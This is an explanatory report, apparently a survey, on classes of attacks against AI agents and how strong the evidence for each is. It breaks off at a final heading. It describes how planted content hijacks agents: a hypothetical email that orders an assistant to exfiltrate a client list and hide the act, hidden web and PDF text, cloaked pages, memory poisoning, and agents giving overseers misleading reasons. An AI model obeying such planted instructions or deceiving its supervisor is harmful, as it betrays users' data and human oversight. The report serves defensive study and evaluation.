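# Classes of attacks on autonomous AI agents and the strength of evidence for each

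## What are the classes of attack on AI agents?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task over several steps, reading information from its surroundings and using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. People use agents to sort mail, write software and shop online. An agent works with its user's permissions, but much of what it reads comes from people the user has never met. Anyone who can write something an agent will read may therefore be able to steer what it does. Security researchers have described many such attacks, and others that tamper with the agent's tools or the model itself, and have classified them in several competing ways.

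### How an agent works

A language model takes a text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Other software turns the model into an agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts of an agent: the model, a memory, a set of tools, and the environment the tools reach. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. Some tools fetch information, for instance by searching the web or opening a file, and others change something, by sending a message or running a command. The memory keeps records of earlier work, which the software can retrieve when they look relevant.

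The context is everything the model receives as input when it produces its next step. It includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and any results the tools have returned. An agent runs in a loop in which the model produces a step, the software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model produces another step from the longer context. The loop ends when the model reaches a final answer.

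Suppose a bookkeeper asks her email assistant to go through the morning's mail and draft replies to anything urgent. The model calls the mail tool, and the software puts the full text of twelve messages into the context. One message, from a stranger, contains an ordinary question about an invoice, followed by a paragraph telling the assistant to find the firm's client list and send it to an outside address. Security researchers call such a paragraph the payload, the part of planted content that is meant to change the agent's behaviour. The context now contains two requests, the bookkeeper's and the stranger's. If the model follows the stranger's, it calls the search tool, which adds the client list to the context, and then emails the list to the outside address. Sending private data to a place the attacker controls is called exfiltration. The assistant might also save a note that client lists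 go to this address, and then the email would still affect its work next week, even after the bookkeeper had deleted it.

The attack can fail at several points along this path. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of published attacks, divides the path into stages: someone inserts the content, the agent comes across it, the model interprets it, the agent acts on it, and the effect may then persist or spread. A sixth stage, detection and recovery, belongs to the defenders. The stranger controls only the insertion. The assistant may never open the message, or it may mention the odd paragraph to the bookkeeper and carry on. When an agent pursues the attacker's goal instead of the user's, researchers call this hijacking. The hijacking is partial if the agent only starts on the attacker's task, say by searching for the list, and full if the list leaves the firm.

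### Why a model can take data for orders

The bookkeeper can easily tell her own request from a stranger's, but the model receives both as tokens in one sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this point by comparing the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form that expects, for example, a surname. Programmers can prevent this because a database can accept the command and the surname through separate channels. A language model has no separate channels, and in the NCSC's words, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC warns that prompt injection may never be as fully preventable as SQL injection.

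Developers try to separate instructions from data by scanning for suspicious text, marking passages as data, and training models to rank real instructions above anything in the data that resembles one. The NCSC regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that lacks it. They can make a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but an attacker who can try many wordings may still find one that works. Kim and colleagues describe the same weakness in terms of data flow. In ordinary software, programming languages and access controls limit where data can travel, whereas in an agent, text from any input may influence any output.

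Indirect prompt injection places instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent treats them as orders. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) makes the usual assumptions that the agent, its tools and the mail provider are all trustworthy and work as designed. The attacker cannot change the system prompt or the user's request, and can only write an email or a review comment that the agent may later retrieve. The paper also describes a variant that makes it harder to distinguish trusted data from untrusted data. An attacker who knows the format in which the agent receives data inserts delimiters, the marks that separate one item from the next. A single message in the bookkeeper's inbox might then look like two, with the second apparently from her manager.

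In direct prompt injection, the attacker has access to the user's side of the conversation and can add instructions to the input itself. Kim and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect injection by this access, and they consider the position of an outsider who lacks it the most constrained but highly realistic. The Record gives an example from the NCSC's warning, in which a job applicant types nothing into the recruiter's software but hides a line in a CV telling it to approve the CV for interview.

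Jailbreaking differs from injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. "Injection" describes how a text reached the model, so one text can be both. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), for example, discusses jailbreaks that an attacker embeds in a web page for an agent to read. The stranger's email needs no jailbreak, because sending a document to a correspondent is an ordinary task for an assistant and safety training gives the model little reason to refuse.

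An assistant in this position is a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Franklin and colleagues, who credit the term to a 1988 article by Hardy, apply it to exfiltration. The attacker cannot read the client list but the agent can, so the attacker gets the agent to read it and send it. No password leaks and no access rule is broken, because the assistant has permission for every step. The NCSC calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends thinking about the problem in those terms. The Record noted that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not work for language models. A developer can still limit the assistant's authority. The stranger has much less to gain from an assistant that can read mail but not send it, or that has no access to the client list.

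### Six classes by target

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the agent's working cycle that they target, and call the planted content a trap.

Content injection targets an agent's perception. A person sees the finished web page, but an agent may receive the underlying code, where an attacker can place a payload in comments, labels for screen readers or text that the styling hides. The class also includes servers that recognise a visiting agent and send it a different page, and payloads encoded in an image's pixels or hidden in the syntax of formatting languages such as Markdown. The stranger's email would belong here if its crucial paragraph were white text on a white background, so that the bookkeeper could open the email without noticing the paragraph.

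An attacker can also influence an agent without giving it a command. Suppose the stranger's email only describes a certain supplier, in confident, official-sounding language, as the standard choice in the industry, and the bookkeeper later asks her assistant to compare suppliers. A filter that looks for planted orders would find nothing. Franklin and colleagues call this semantic manipulation and say it targets the agent's reasoning. They define the class by the absence of overt commands, but include malicious instructions disguised as a security exercise to get past an automated checker. They also include what they call persona hyperstition, in which public descriptions of a model's personality reach the model through search or training and pull its output towards the description.

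Misleading content does not always come from an attacker. *Attacks by Content* (2025) grades such content by intention, from rumours that are false but not meant to deceive, through satire and ordinary disinformation, to "botbait", which is disinformation written specifically for AI agents. An agent that repeats a rumour may harm its user as much as one deceived by botbait.

Cognitive state attacks target an agent's memory and learning. Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a collection of documents and copy relevant passages into the context. An attacker who gets a false document into the collection can make the agent treat it as fact. An attacker can also tamper with the agent's own stored notes, as with the note about where client lists go, or corrupt the worked examples or feedback from which a model picks up a pattern during a task. Persistence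 is typical of these attacks but not required. Poisoned documents and notes can outlast the session in which they arrived, while corrupted examples may do their damage at once and then disappear.

Behavioural control attacks use explicit commands to direct what the agent does. The stranger's email falls into this class in its plainest form, where the paragraph is in full view. The paper also lists exfiltration, embedded jailbreaks and an attack on orchestrators, which are agents that divide a task and hand the parts to other agents. In that attack, planted text causes an orchestrator to start a helper agent whose instructions come from the attacker and which runs with the orchestrator's privileges.

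A systemic attack targets a population of agents, each of which may be working as intended. Agents built on the same few models tend to respond alike to the same signal, so a false report could send thousands of them after one scarce resource, called congestion, or start a cascade in which each agent reacts to the others' reactions. An attacker might also plant a public signal that leads pricing agents to coordinate without any agreement between them, or split a payload into harmless-looking pieces that become dangerous only when cooperating agents combine what they have read. The last type is the Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many independent participants to sway a group's decision.

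Human-in-the-loop attacks use the agent against the person supervising it. The assistant could send the bookkeeper so many requests for approval that she stops reading them, or describe the transfer of the client list as a routine backup in such technical terms that she approves it. These attacks exploit automation bias, the human tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine reports. Franklin and colleagues name no varieties of this class, though they divide the other five classes into eighteen varieties, with three to five in each.

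### One email, several classes

A single message can fall into most of these classes at once. If the stranger hides the paragraph in white text and uses it to order the assistant to send the client list, store the outside address for later, and tell the bookkeeper that nothing unusual happened, the message is content injection, behavioural control, a cognitive state attack and a human-in-the-loop attack. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their classes may overlap. This is because they define content injection by its route into the agent and behavioural control by its effect, and nearly every effect needs some route. They cite the same benchmark of web agents, WASP, in support of both classes, so a reader who counted studies class by class would count it twice.

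To avoid double counting, Truong-Le and colleagues assign each of the 284 attacks they extracted to exactly one of eight classes, based on the decisive causal mechanism. For example, a malicious email on its own counts as prompt injection, but an attack that could not work without a poisoned note in the agent's memory counts as memory poisoning. Their scheme also covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and "skills", reusable packages of instructions and scripts that users install in an agent.

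| Class in Truong-Le and colleagues | What decides membership | Nearest class in Franklin and colleagues (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | The agent treats untrusted data as instructions | Content injection, behavioural control |
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | The attacker manipulates a tool's description or interface | None |
| Memory and RAG poisoning | The attack depends on a poisoned memory or document store | Cognitive state |
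| Multi-agent attacks | The attack depends on one agent influencing another | Systemic, in part |
| Backdoors and triggered compromise | A trigger sets off behaviour that the attacker implanted earlier | None |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | The attack exploits the agent's ability to run code or operate a computer | Behavioural control, in part |
| Agent skills and supply-chain attacks | A reusable component carries the attack | None |
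| Goal, task and planning manipulation | The attacker alters the agent's goals, task state or plan | Semantic manipulation, loosely |

The three rows without a counterpart show what Franklin and colleagues leave out. They cover content that an agent encounters in its environment, so they have no separate class for malicious tools, tampered skills or models with hidden triggers. Truong-Le and colleagues have different gaps, which are deliberate. They included only attacks with a concrete path and a security effect beyond an undesirable text response, and they excluded bias and speculative scenarios. These criteria rule out much of semantic manipulation, since a slanted comparison of suppliers is only text, and most of the scenarios about whole markets of agents. They also leave no class for attacks on the human overseer. Truong-Le and colleagues do note, in a discussion of weak defences, that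 an agent can undermine human approval by giving misleading reasons for its actions.

Two other surveys classify attacks differently. Kim and colleagues separate an attack's route from its effect, listing six attack vectors and seven risks. The stranger's email would have indirect prompt injection as its vector, and wrong instruction following and private data leakage as its risks. This is tidier than a single list, but it too includes the human supervisor only as a defence, never as a target. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to any sorting by type of attack because it doesn't show a designer which component needs protection or how long an attack may lie dormant. He instead proposes a grid of seven architectural layers and four time spans. Franklin and colleagues' classes do name the component, so only the objection about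 time applies to them. It applies most obviously to the cognitive state class, which includes both a corrupted example that works within minutes and a false memory that may stay dormant for weeks.

Although its classes overlap, the six-class scheme is the broadest, because only it has separate classes for both market-wide failures (systemic traps) and the deception of human supervisors (human-in-the-loop traps). Franklin and colleagues write that these two classes are "more theoretical" than the others and that they expect such traps to emerge as economies of agents grow. They describe the evidence on systemic attacks as preliminary and the targeting of human supervisors as largely unexplored. Matija Franklin, the first author, sounded far more certain on X, where he wrote that "Every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks", as The Decoder reported in *Google Deepmind study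 exposes six "traps"*.

A proof of concept is a demonstration by researchers that an attack can work, without a real victim, so one successful experiment per class would make the public statement true without contradicting the paper's caution. The statement is harder to defend if "type" means the eighteen varieties. Franklin and colleagues call the attack by scattered fragments "more hypothetical". They support it with experiments on hidden triggers in language models, from which they infer what would happen if different agents each handled one fragment. For cascades and collusion, they rely partly on the stock-market crash of May 2010 and on studies of pricing algorithms, neither of which involved language-model agents. Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether a failure in another kind of automated system counts as a demonstration of an attack on language-model agents.

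## What makes evidence for an attack strong or weak?

Most published evidence on attacks, like the stock-market crash of May 2010, doesn't directly show what readers want to know about AI agents, so they have to infer it from what was observed. How much they have to infer depends largely on where the observation comes from.

### Six kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
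|---|---|---|
| Argument or analogy | A plausible mechanism, often one already seen in another kind of system | Whether language-model agents behave that way |
| Simulation | What follows from the rules of an artificial world, such as an invented market | Whether real systems follow those rules |
| Sandbox test | How often a real model obeys a payload when its tools and accounts are isolated or fake | Whether anyone would attack this way, and whether a product's other defences would stop it |
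| Proof of concept on a deployed product | That an attack got past the product's defences on a particular day | How often the attack works, and whether any criminal uses it |
| Attempt found in the wild | That someone outside research is trying | Whether any agent read the content, or obeyed it |
| Confirmed harm to a real victim | That every step of the attack worked at least once | How many other attempts failed or went unnoticed |

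The line between a simulation and a sandbox test is blurry. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment from ETH Zurich, gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, chat and banking, but a real model decides how to use them. AgentDojo experiments count as sandbox tests in this report. An experiment where researchers also invent the prices, the rival agents and the rules of trade is further from any system in use.

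Each kind of evidence in the table supports a different claim, so the table does not rank them from weakest to strongest. If a scan of the web found the same hidden payload on 500 pages, that would be good evidence that attackers exist, but it is possible that no agent has ever obeyed the payload. If an agent in a sandbox obeyed it in 300 out of 1,000 trials, that would be far better evidence that the attack works, but no evidence that anyone uses it. Even confirmed harm has limits as evidence, because a rate can't be calculated from a single theft and victims only report the attacks they notice. A class of attack has strong support when several kinds of evidence fill each other's gaps.

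MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, uses a shorter scale in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a mock attack or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The definition of "realized" requires use but not success, so a failed attempt and a successful theft could get the same label.

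Surveys sometimes blur these distinctions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) says that a critical threat "occurred" in mid-2025 with EchoLeak, an exploit in which an email could make Microsoft Copilot send out private data without any action by the user. "Occurred" suggests that there was a victim, but the paper describes only what such emails could do, which a proof of concept is enough to establish. It also cites a finding by Lupinacci and colleagues that 94.4% of leading agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. Because this is the share of agents rather than of attempts, nearly all attempts could still have failed.

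### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack meets the study's own criterion of success, so it depends heavily on that criterion and on which trials are counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Participants wrote payloads for a fixed spot in an email, file or web page. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. There were 8,648 successes, or 3.2% of attempts. However, participants could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The same successes were 12.8% of submissions.

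The criterion for success affects the reported rate as much as the denominator does. About 16% of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, but the published rate is 8.5% because only about half of those also met the study's conditions for concealment in the reply. Counting partial hijacking also raises the rate, since it includes attacks that get the assistant to search for the client list but do nothing further.

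A person or program also has to decide whether each attempt met the criterion. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how mistakes in that decision distort the measured success rate. If a judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, a true rate *a* will appear on average as *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). For example, if the true rate is 1% and the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures, the measured rate will be about 2.9%, and most of that will be wrongly flagged failures. The problem is worst for jailbreaks, the subject of the paper, because someone must decide whether a reply is harmful, whereas in a test of agents a program can often check whether the attack succeeded, such as whether an email was sent.

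The strength of the evidence also depends on the attacker's access. Competitors could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger, while the stranger who writes to the bookkeeper doesn't know what she has asked her assistant to do or what tools it has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. The bound does not cover an attacker who can watch the agent's response and write again.

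Results also depend on which test cases the researchers choose. In the competition, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that called tools, 3.13% on agents that operated a computer screen and 2.51% on coding agents, so a different mix of scenarios would have changed the overall figure. The choice of payloads can matter even more. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 payloads that had already succeeded against at least one model. None of the payloads that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant. The 44 payloads that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A test set of attacks collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost immune.

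For the same reason, an old set of attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. In the rerun, 45% of the payloads succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may be more robust in general, or it may only resist attacks written for older models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, compared existing and new attacks on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking environments. An attack revised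 in response to the defence it faces is called adaptive. A low success rate for non-adaptive attacks is weak evidence of safety, because real attackers can revise their attacks.

### Repeated attempts and small samples

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that each attempt works.

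Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be well below or well above 63%. It is lower if the 1% is an average over unequal targets. Suppose half of all agents never obey a certain payload and the other half obey it 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts against a randomly chosen agent will succeed at least once only about 43% of the time. If one agent in a hundred always obeys and the rest never do, repeating the attack on the same agent leaves the chance of success at 1%. The figure also falls if a defender notices the first few attempts and blocks the sender, and rises if the attacker learns from each failure.

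CAISI gave an agent five malicious tasks, which succeeded 57% of the time on average. When it tried each attack 25 times and counted any success, the average rose only to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of an attack failing all 25 times would be less than one in a billion. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder than others, and repeating the attack did little to help with those.

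Two studies with similar results may therefore report very different success rates, depending on whether they count attempts or goals. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts, but succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (35%). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and over 62,000 successes, a rate of roughly 3.4%. Even so, every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour in the test. With a selected set of these attacks, one query was enough for 20% to 60% of behaviours, and ten queries were enough for nearly all of them on most models.

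Chouldechova and colleagues found that differences in the number of tries had misled researchers comparing jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues had reported 89% success for their new method and 31% for an established one, but they gave the new method 392 tries at each request and the older one a single try. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model, 50 times each and got at least one compliant answer for 83% of them. In another comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model, although the two studies used different judges.

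Small samples also weaken evidence. If an attack works ten times out of ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 69% to 100%. The interval excludes rates below 69% because they would produce ten successes in a row less than 2.5% of the time. By the same calculation, if a defence stops ten attacks out of ten, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 31%.

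More trials narrow the interval around a measured rate, but they don't make an unrealistic test more realistic. They may also narrow the interval less than they seem to, since thousands of attempts by one person who reuses a template carry less information than the same number by different people working separately. Dziemian and colleagues report a rate of 4.82% for tool-using agents, with an interval of 4.68% to 4.96%, but a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

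### From a success rate to expected harm

A success rate measures how often an agent obeys a payload once it has met one. Expected harm is the chance of meeting the attack, times the chance of obeying it, times the chance of having the access it needs, times the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bookkeeper's assistant reads 10,000 messages a year and that one in 2,000 carries a payload. It obeys 2% of payloads, and in half of those cases it has the necessary access. That makes 5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.05 thefts a year, or one every twenty years. If a theft costs the firm £40,000, the expected loss is £2,000 a year. If the firm restricts the assistant so that it has the necessary access in only 5% of cases, the expected loss drops to £200 a year, even though the assistant obeys payloads just as often.

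An attack that rarely succeeds can matter more than one that usually does, if agents meet it far more often. An attack that works 80% of the time but appears once in ten million messages will hijack an agent about 8 times per hundred million messages. One that works 0.5% of the time but appears once in a thousand messages will do so about 500 times. Laboratory studies mostly measure how often agents obey an attack they meet, so estimates of how often they meet one have to come from other sources, such as scans of the web. These factors also affect one another, since attackers have most reason to target agents with valuable access.

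The strength of the evidence for an attack doesn't depend on how much harm the attack could do. One of CAISI's five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to send the stranger the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. A hundred successes on the first would be strong evidence of a small danger. CAISI points out that mass data theft shouldn't be ignored even if it has a low success rate, because its consequences are so much worse. Attacks on whole markets could cause very large losses, but there is little direct evidence for them. Weak evidence makes an attack's probability uncertain, but not necessarily low.

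### What a count of attacks measures

The review by Truong-Le and colleagues gives the most detailed count of published attacks on agents among the surveys discussed here. They screened 186 sources published by July 2026, including papers, security advisories and incident reports, and kept 98. They counted 284 attacks, treating two as the same if they differed only in wording, the model attacked or the attacker's aim. The largest class, attacks through tools, has 70 entries. Prompt injection has 57, from 38 papers, and multi-agent attacks have 18, from 12 papers.

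Truong-Le and colleagues also listed 660 pairs of an attack and a safeguard that some source had explicitly proposed or tested against it. Only 278 of these pairs had been tested. The team rated the protection as strong in 32 of them, meaning that little of the attack's success remained under the tested assumptions. They rated it partial in 107 and limited in 139. The other 382 pairs are untested, so counting them as failures would be a mistake.

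The total of 284 attacks is uncertain because two coders who worked through the sources separately often found different attacks. One found 280 and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct entries appeared on both lists. For the 159 shared entries that both had fully classified, they chose the same class 78.62% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.75. That is respectable, but it measures agreement only on attacks that both coders had already found. A third step settled the disagreements, and another team following the same rules might have reached a different total.

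Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their frequencies reflect the literature they reviewed, not how common the attacks are in practice. Several attacks may also come from a single source, so they are not independent observations. A class can be large because its attacks are dangerous, easy to study or easy to divide into varieties. The coding scheme records whether someone observed an attack in the wild, demonstrated it in a sandbox or only described it in theory. But the paper does not break these levels down by class, so readers cannot assume that all 18 multi-agent attacks were demonstrated.

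*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) separates the attacks people have described from those they have tested. It sorts the threats in 66 studies into 32 families, then looks more closely at 22 studies in which researchers tried an attack on an agent and published code, payloads or data. Sixteen of these tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Published materials make an experiment easier to check, but they do not mean that anyone has repeated it. The selection also leaves out experiments without such materials, so an attack missing from the 22 studies may still have been tested elsewhere.

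Even these 22 studies measure different things. AgentDojo checks whether the attacker's task was carried out in the test environment. One test of AiTM, an attack that alters messages between agents, counts changed answers to multiple-choice questions. MAMA, a study of leaks between agents, measures how much invented personal data the attacker recovers. An average of the three success rates would have no clear meaning.

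### Who publishes the evidence

Truong-Le and colleagues list publication bias among the limits of their review. Researchers whose attacks fail may have nothing to submit, so published success rates for a new attack are likely to be higher than a typical attacker would get. Real incidents may instead be underreported, because a company that loses data through its assistant has reasons not to disclose it.

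Commercial interests can also influence what is published. Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, introduced the results on its website in a post by Dziemian (2026), which emphasised that "No model was immune." This is true, but the line omits the conditions that favoured the attackers. *What Happens When You Give AI Agents Real Power*, from Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, cites the company's own survey to argue that an academic study of agents is especially urgent. (The study is also titled *Agents of Chaos*, but is not the review by Truong-Le and colleagues.) According to the survey, 63% of organisations cannot enforce limits on what their agents do, and 60% cannot terminate a misbehaving one. These figures describe companies' controls and do not show that anyone has attacked them.

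Model developers have the opposite incentive, to show that their products are safe. The paper's co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and listed them in a random order, which reduces one source of bias. The co-authors also include staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, which both received the full set of attacks. The public received only 95, all of which worked against Qwen and none against any closed model. Withholding the rest makes misuse harder but prevents outsiders from fully checking the rates.

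Several publications can also report the same results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same competition as the research paper and the Gray Swan post. The three differ in emphasis but rest on the same attempts against the same 13 models, so they count as one piece of evidence.

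## Do hidden instructions in web pages and files reach agents?

Hidden instructions can affect an agent only if they enter its context, which depends on how the agent's software reads the page. Some agents receive the page's source code (HTML), and others receive plain text extracted from it, a simplified outline of the page, or a screenshot. A few receive the server's whole response, including the headers sent before the page. White text on a white background is in the source code and usually in the extracted text, but it is invisible in a screenshot. PDF files vary in the same way, because some programs read the characters stored in the file and others read an image of each page.

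### Text in the code but not on the screen

Hidden text is the simplest of the four ways to conceal instructions in content injection attacks. It works only on agents that read source code or extracted text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) traces the technique's prominence to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on personal web pages could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information.

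Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built 282 web pages in pairs. Both pages in a pair had the same visible content, but one also contained an instruction hidden with one of eight techniques, chosen at random. They gave the source code and the visible text to two open models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B, and asked for a one-paragraph summary. They checked the summaries by hand and found that the instruction had influenced 41 of Llama's 140 (29%) and 22 of Gemma's 140 (16%).

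All of these successes came from four techniques: page-description tags, comments in the code, fully transparent text and, in two cases, a hidden script. The other four techniques never worked. They included screen-reader labels and image descriptions, although the abstract gives both as examples of elements that can manipulate a model. Text blocks with their display switched off also failed. Programs that extract visible text usually drop such blocks but keep transparent text, so the models may have received the transparent instructions twice.

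The test was easy for the attacker in some ways. The published example of a successful attack is a summary written in the voice of a pirate, a harmless change of style that a model has little reason to refuse. The page it summarised was meaningless business jargon, so the model had little else to write about. Verma and Yadav also report that paired summaries had an average similarity in meaning of about 0.70, where 1 would be identical. But two summaries of the same clean page would also differ, and without a measure of that difference, we can't tell how much the instructions changed.

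### Hidden text in manuscripts

Researchers have studied hidden text most closely in scientific peer review, where some authors hide requests for praise in their papers in case a reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot. The attack works only if the text survives the conversion of the PDF and the model then follows it. Keuper (2025) tested these steps separately in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*. White text and tiny text both survived conversion by ChatGPT's web service, the common PDF reader PyMuPDF, and Mistral's document reader when it worked from the file. Neither survived conversion by Google's Gemini web service, or by Mistral's reader when it worked from page images.

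For the second step, Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. The instruction was a plain sentence praising or condemning the paper. Keuper placed it directly before the converted text instead of hiding it in the PDF, so the results measure only whether models obey an instruction that has reached them. Praise raised GPT-5 mini's share of favourable ratings from 54% to 100%. Most of the other commercial models already gave so many favourable ratings that praise could add few. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, favoured 94% of the papers without any instruction, while human reviewers had favoured 43%.

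The hostile sentence is the better test for that reason, and it cut favourable ratings to 0% for five of the ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and both GPT-5 models. Both sentences had little effect on three open models. However, 56% to 70% of those models' reviews gave ratings that are not on the conference's scale, so the models may have been bad at following instructions of any kind.

A favorable review is weaker evidence that a hidden request for praise worked if the model would have praised the paper anyway. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden request from a real manuscript, which asked for a positive review with no negatives. The model listed negatives anyway, and it gave a very high rating with or without the request. The reviewer's own instructions also matter. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* describes a test in which hidden text had no effect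 when the user explicitly asked for critical comments.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested complete review systems, which may put a paper through several steps, on 50 rejected papers containing manipulations that human reviewers had not seen. The results were mixed. The system with the smallest average change in score still had a standard deviation of 2.46 points when a separate model scored its reviews, so the scores of individual papers could change a lot. Two other systems were only mildly affected, each under a different scoring method.

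The best evidence that hidden text reaches models in ordinary use comes from conference organisers who planted it themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 put a hidden instruction in every submitted PDF, directing any model that read the file to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. They then looked for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models.

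The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 people. Someone checked each case by hand, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models had followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The 795 reviews are a minimum, because a reviewer could delete the phrases or rewrite the text, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Nobody knows how many reviewers gave the file to a model, so the count can't be turned into a success rate. The instruction was harmless and compatible with writing a review, so models may have followed it more readily than they would follow an order to steal data.

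Organisers of NeurIPS 2026, a third conference, used similar instructions. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), one reviewer converted his PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible. He at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. His suspicion was reasonable, since ICLR 2026 classifies hidden instructions to models as research misconduct, as *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) notes.

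This form has the strongest support of the four. In sandbox tests, models often obeyed the hidden text. The ICML case shows that this also happens outside the laboratory, where an invisible line in a file affected a document that a person submitted. Most of the tests used models that wrote summaries or reviews and had no tools, so they show that hidden text can alter a model's output, but not that it can lead to harmful actions.

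### Pages that only agents receive

A website can also show people a harmless page and send agents a different one, which is called cloaking. The malicious instructions can be in plain view on the agent's version, so the attack can work whatever format the agent receives the page in, including a screenshot. The server only has to recognise that the visitor is an agent. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) lists signs it could use, such as traces left by browser-automation software, an internet address in a data centre, or identifying details that the agent's developer has published.

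To test the idea, Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, built an internal website that showed people ordinary programming documentation but showed agents a request to prove their identity with a secret value stored on the user's machine. Zychlinski sent the coding agent Cursor to the site using Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn, and reports that the attack succeeded in all cases.

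The paper does not give the number of trials or how reliably the server told agents from people. If each model was tested once, three successes out of three could reflect a true rate as low as 29%, by the same calculation that gave 69% for ten out of ten. The test was a proof of concept on a real product, using a website made for the purpose. It makes cloaking against agents plausible, especially as criminals have long used cloaking to hide phishing pages from security scanners, but the paper does not measure how many real sites do this to agents.

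### Pictures, sound and formatting

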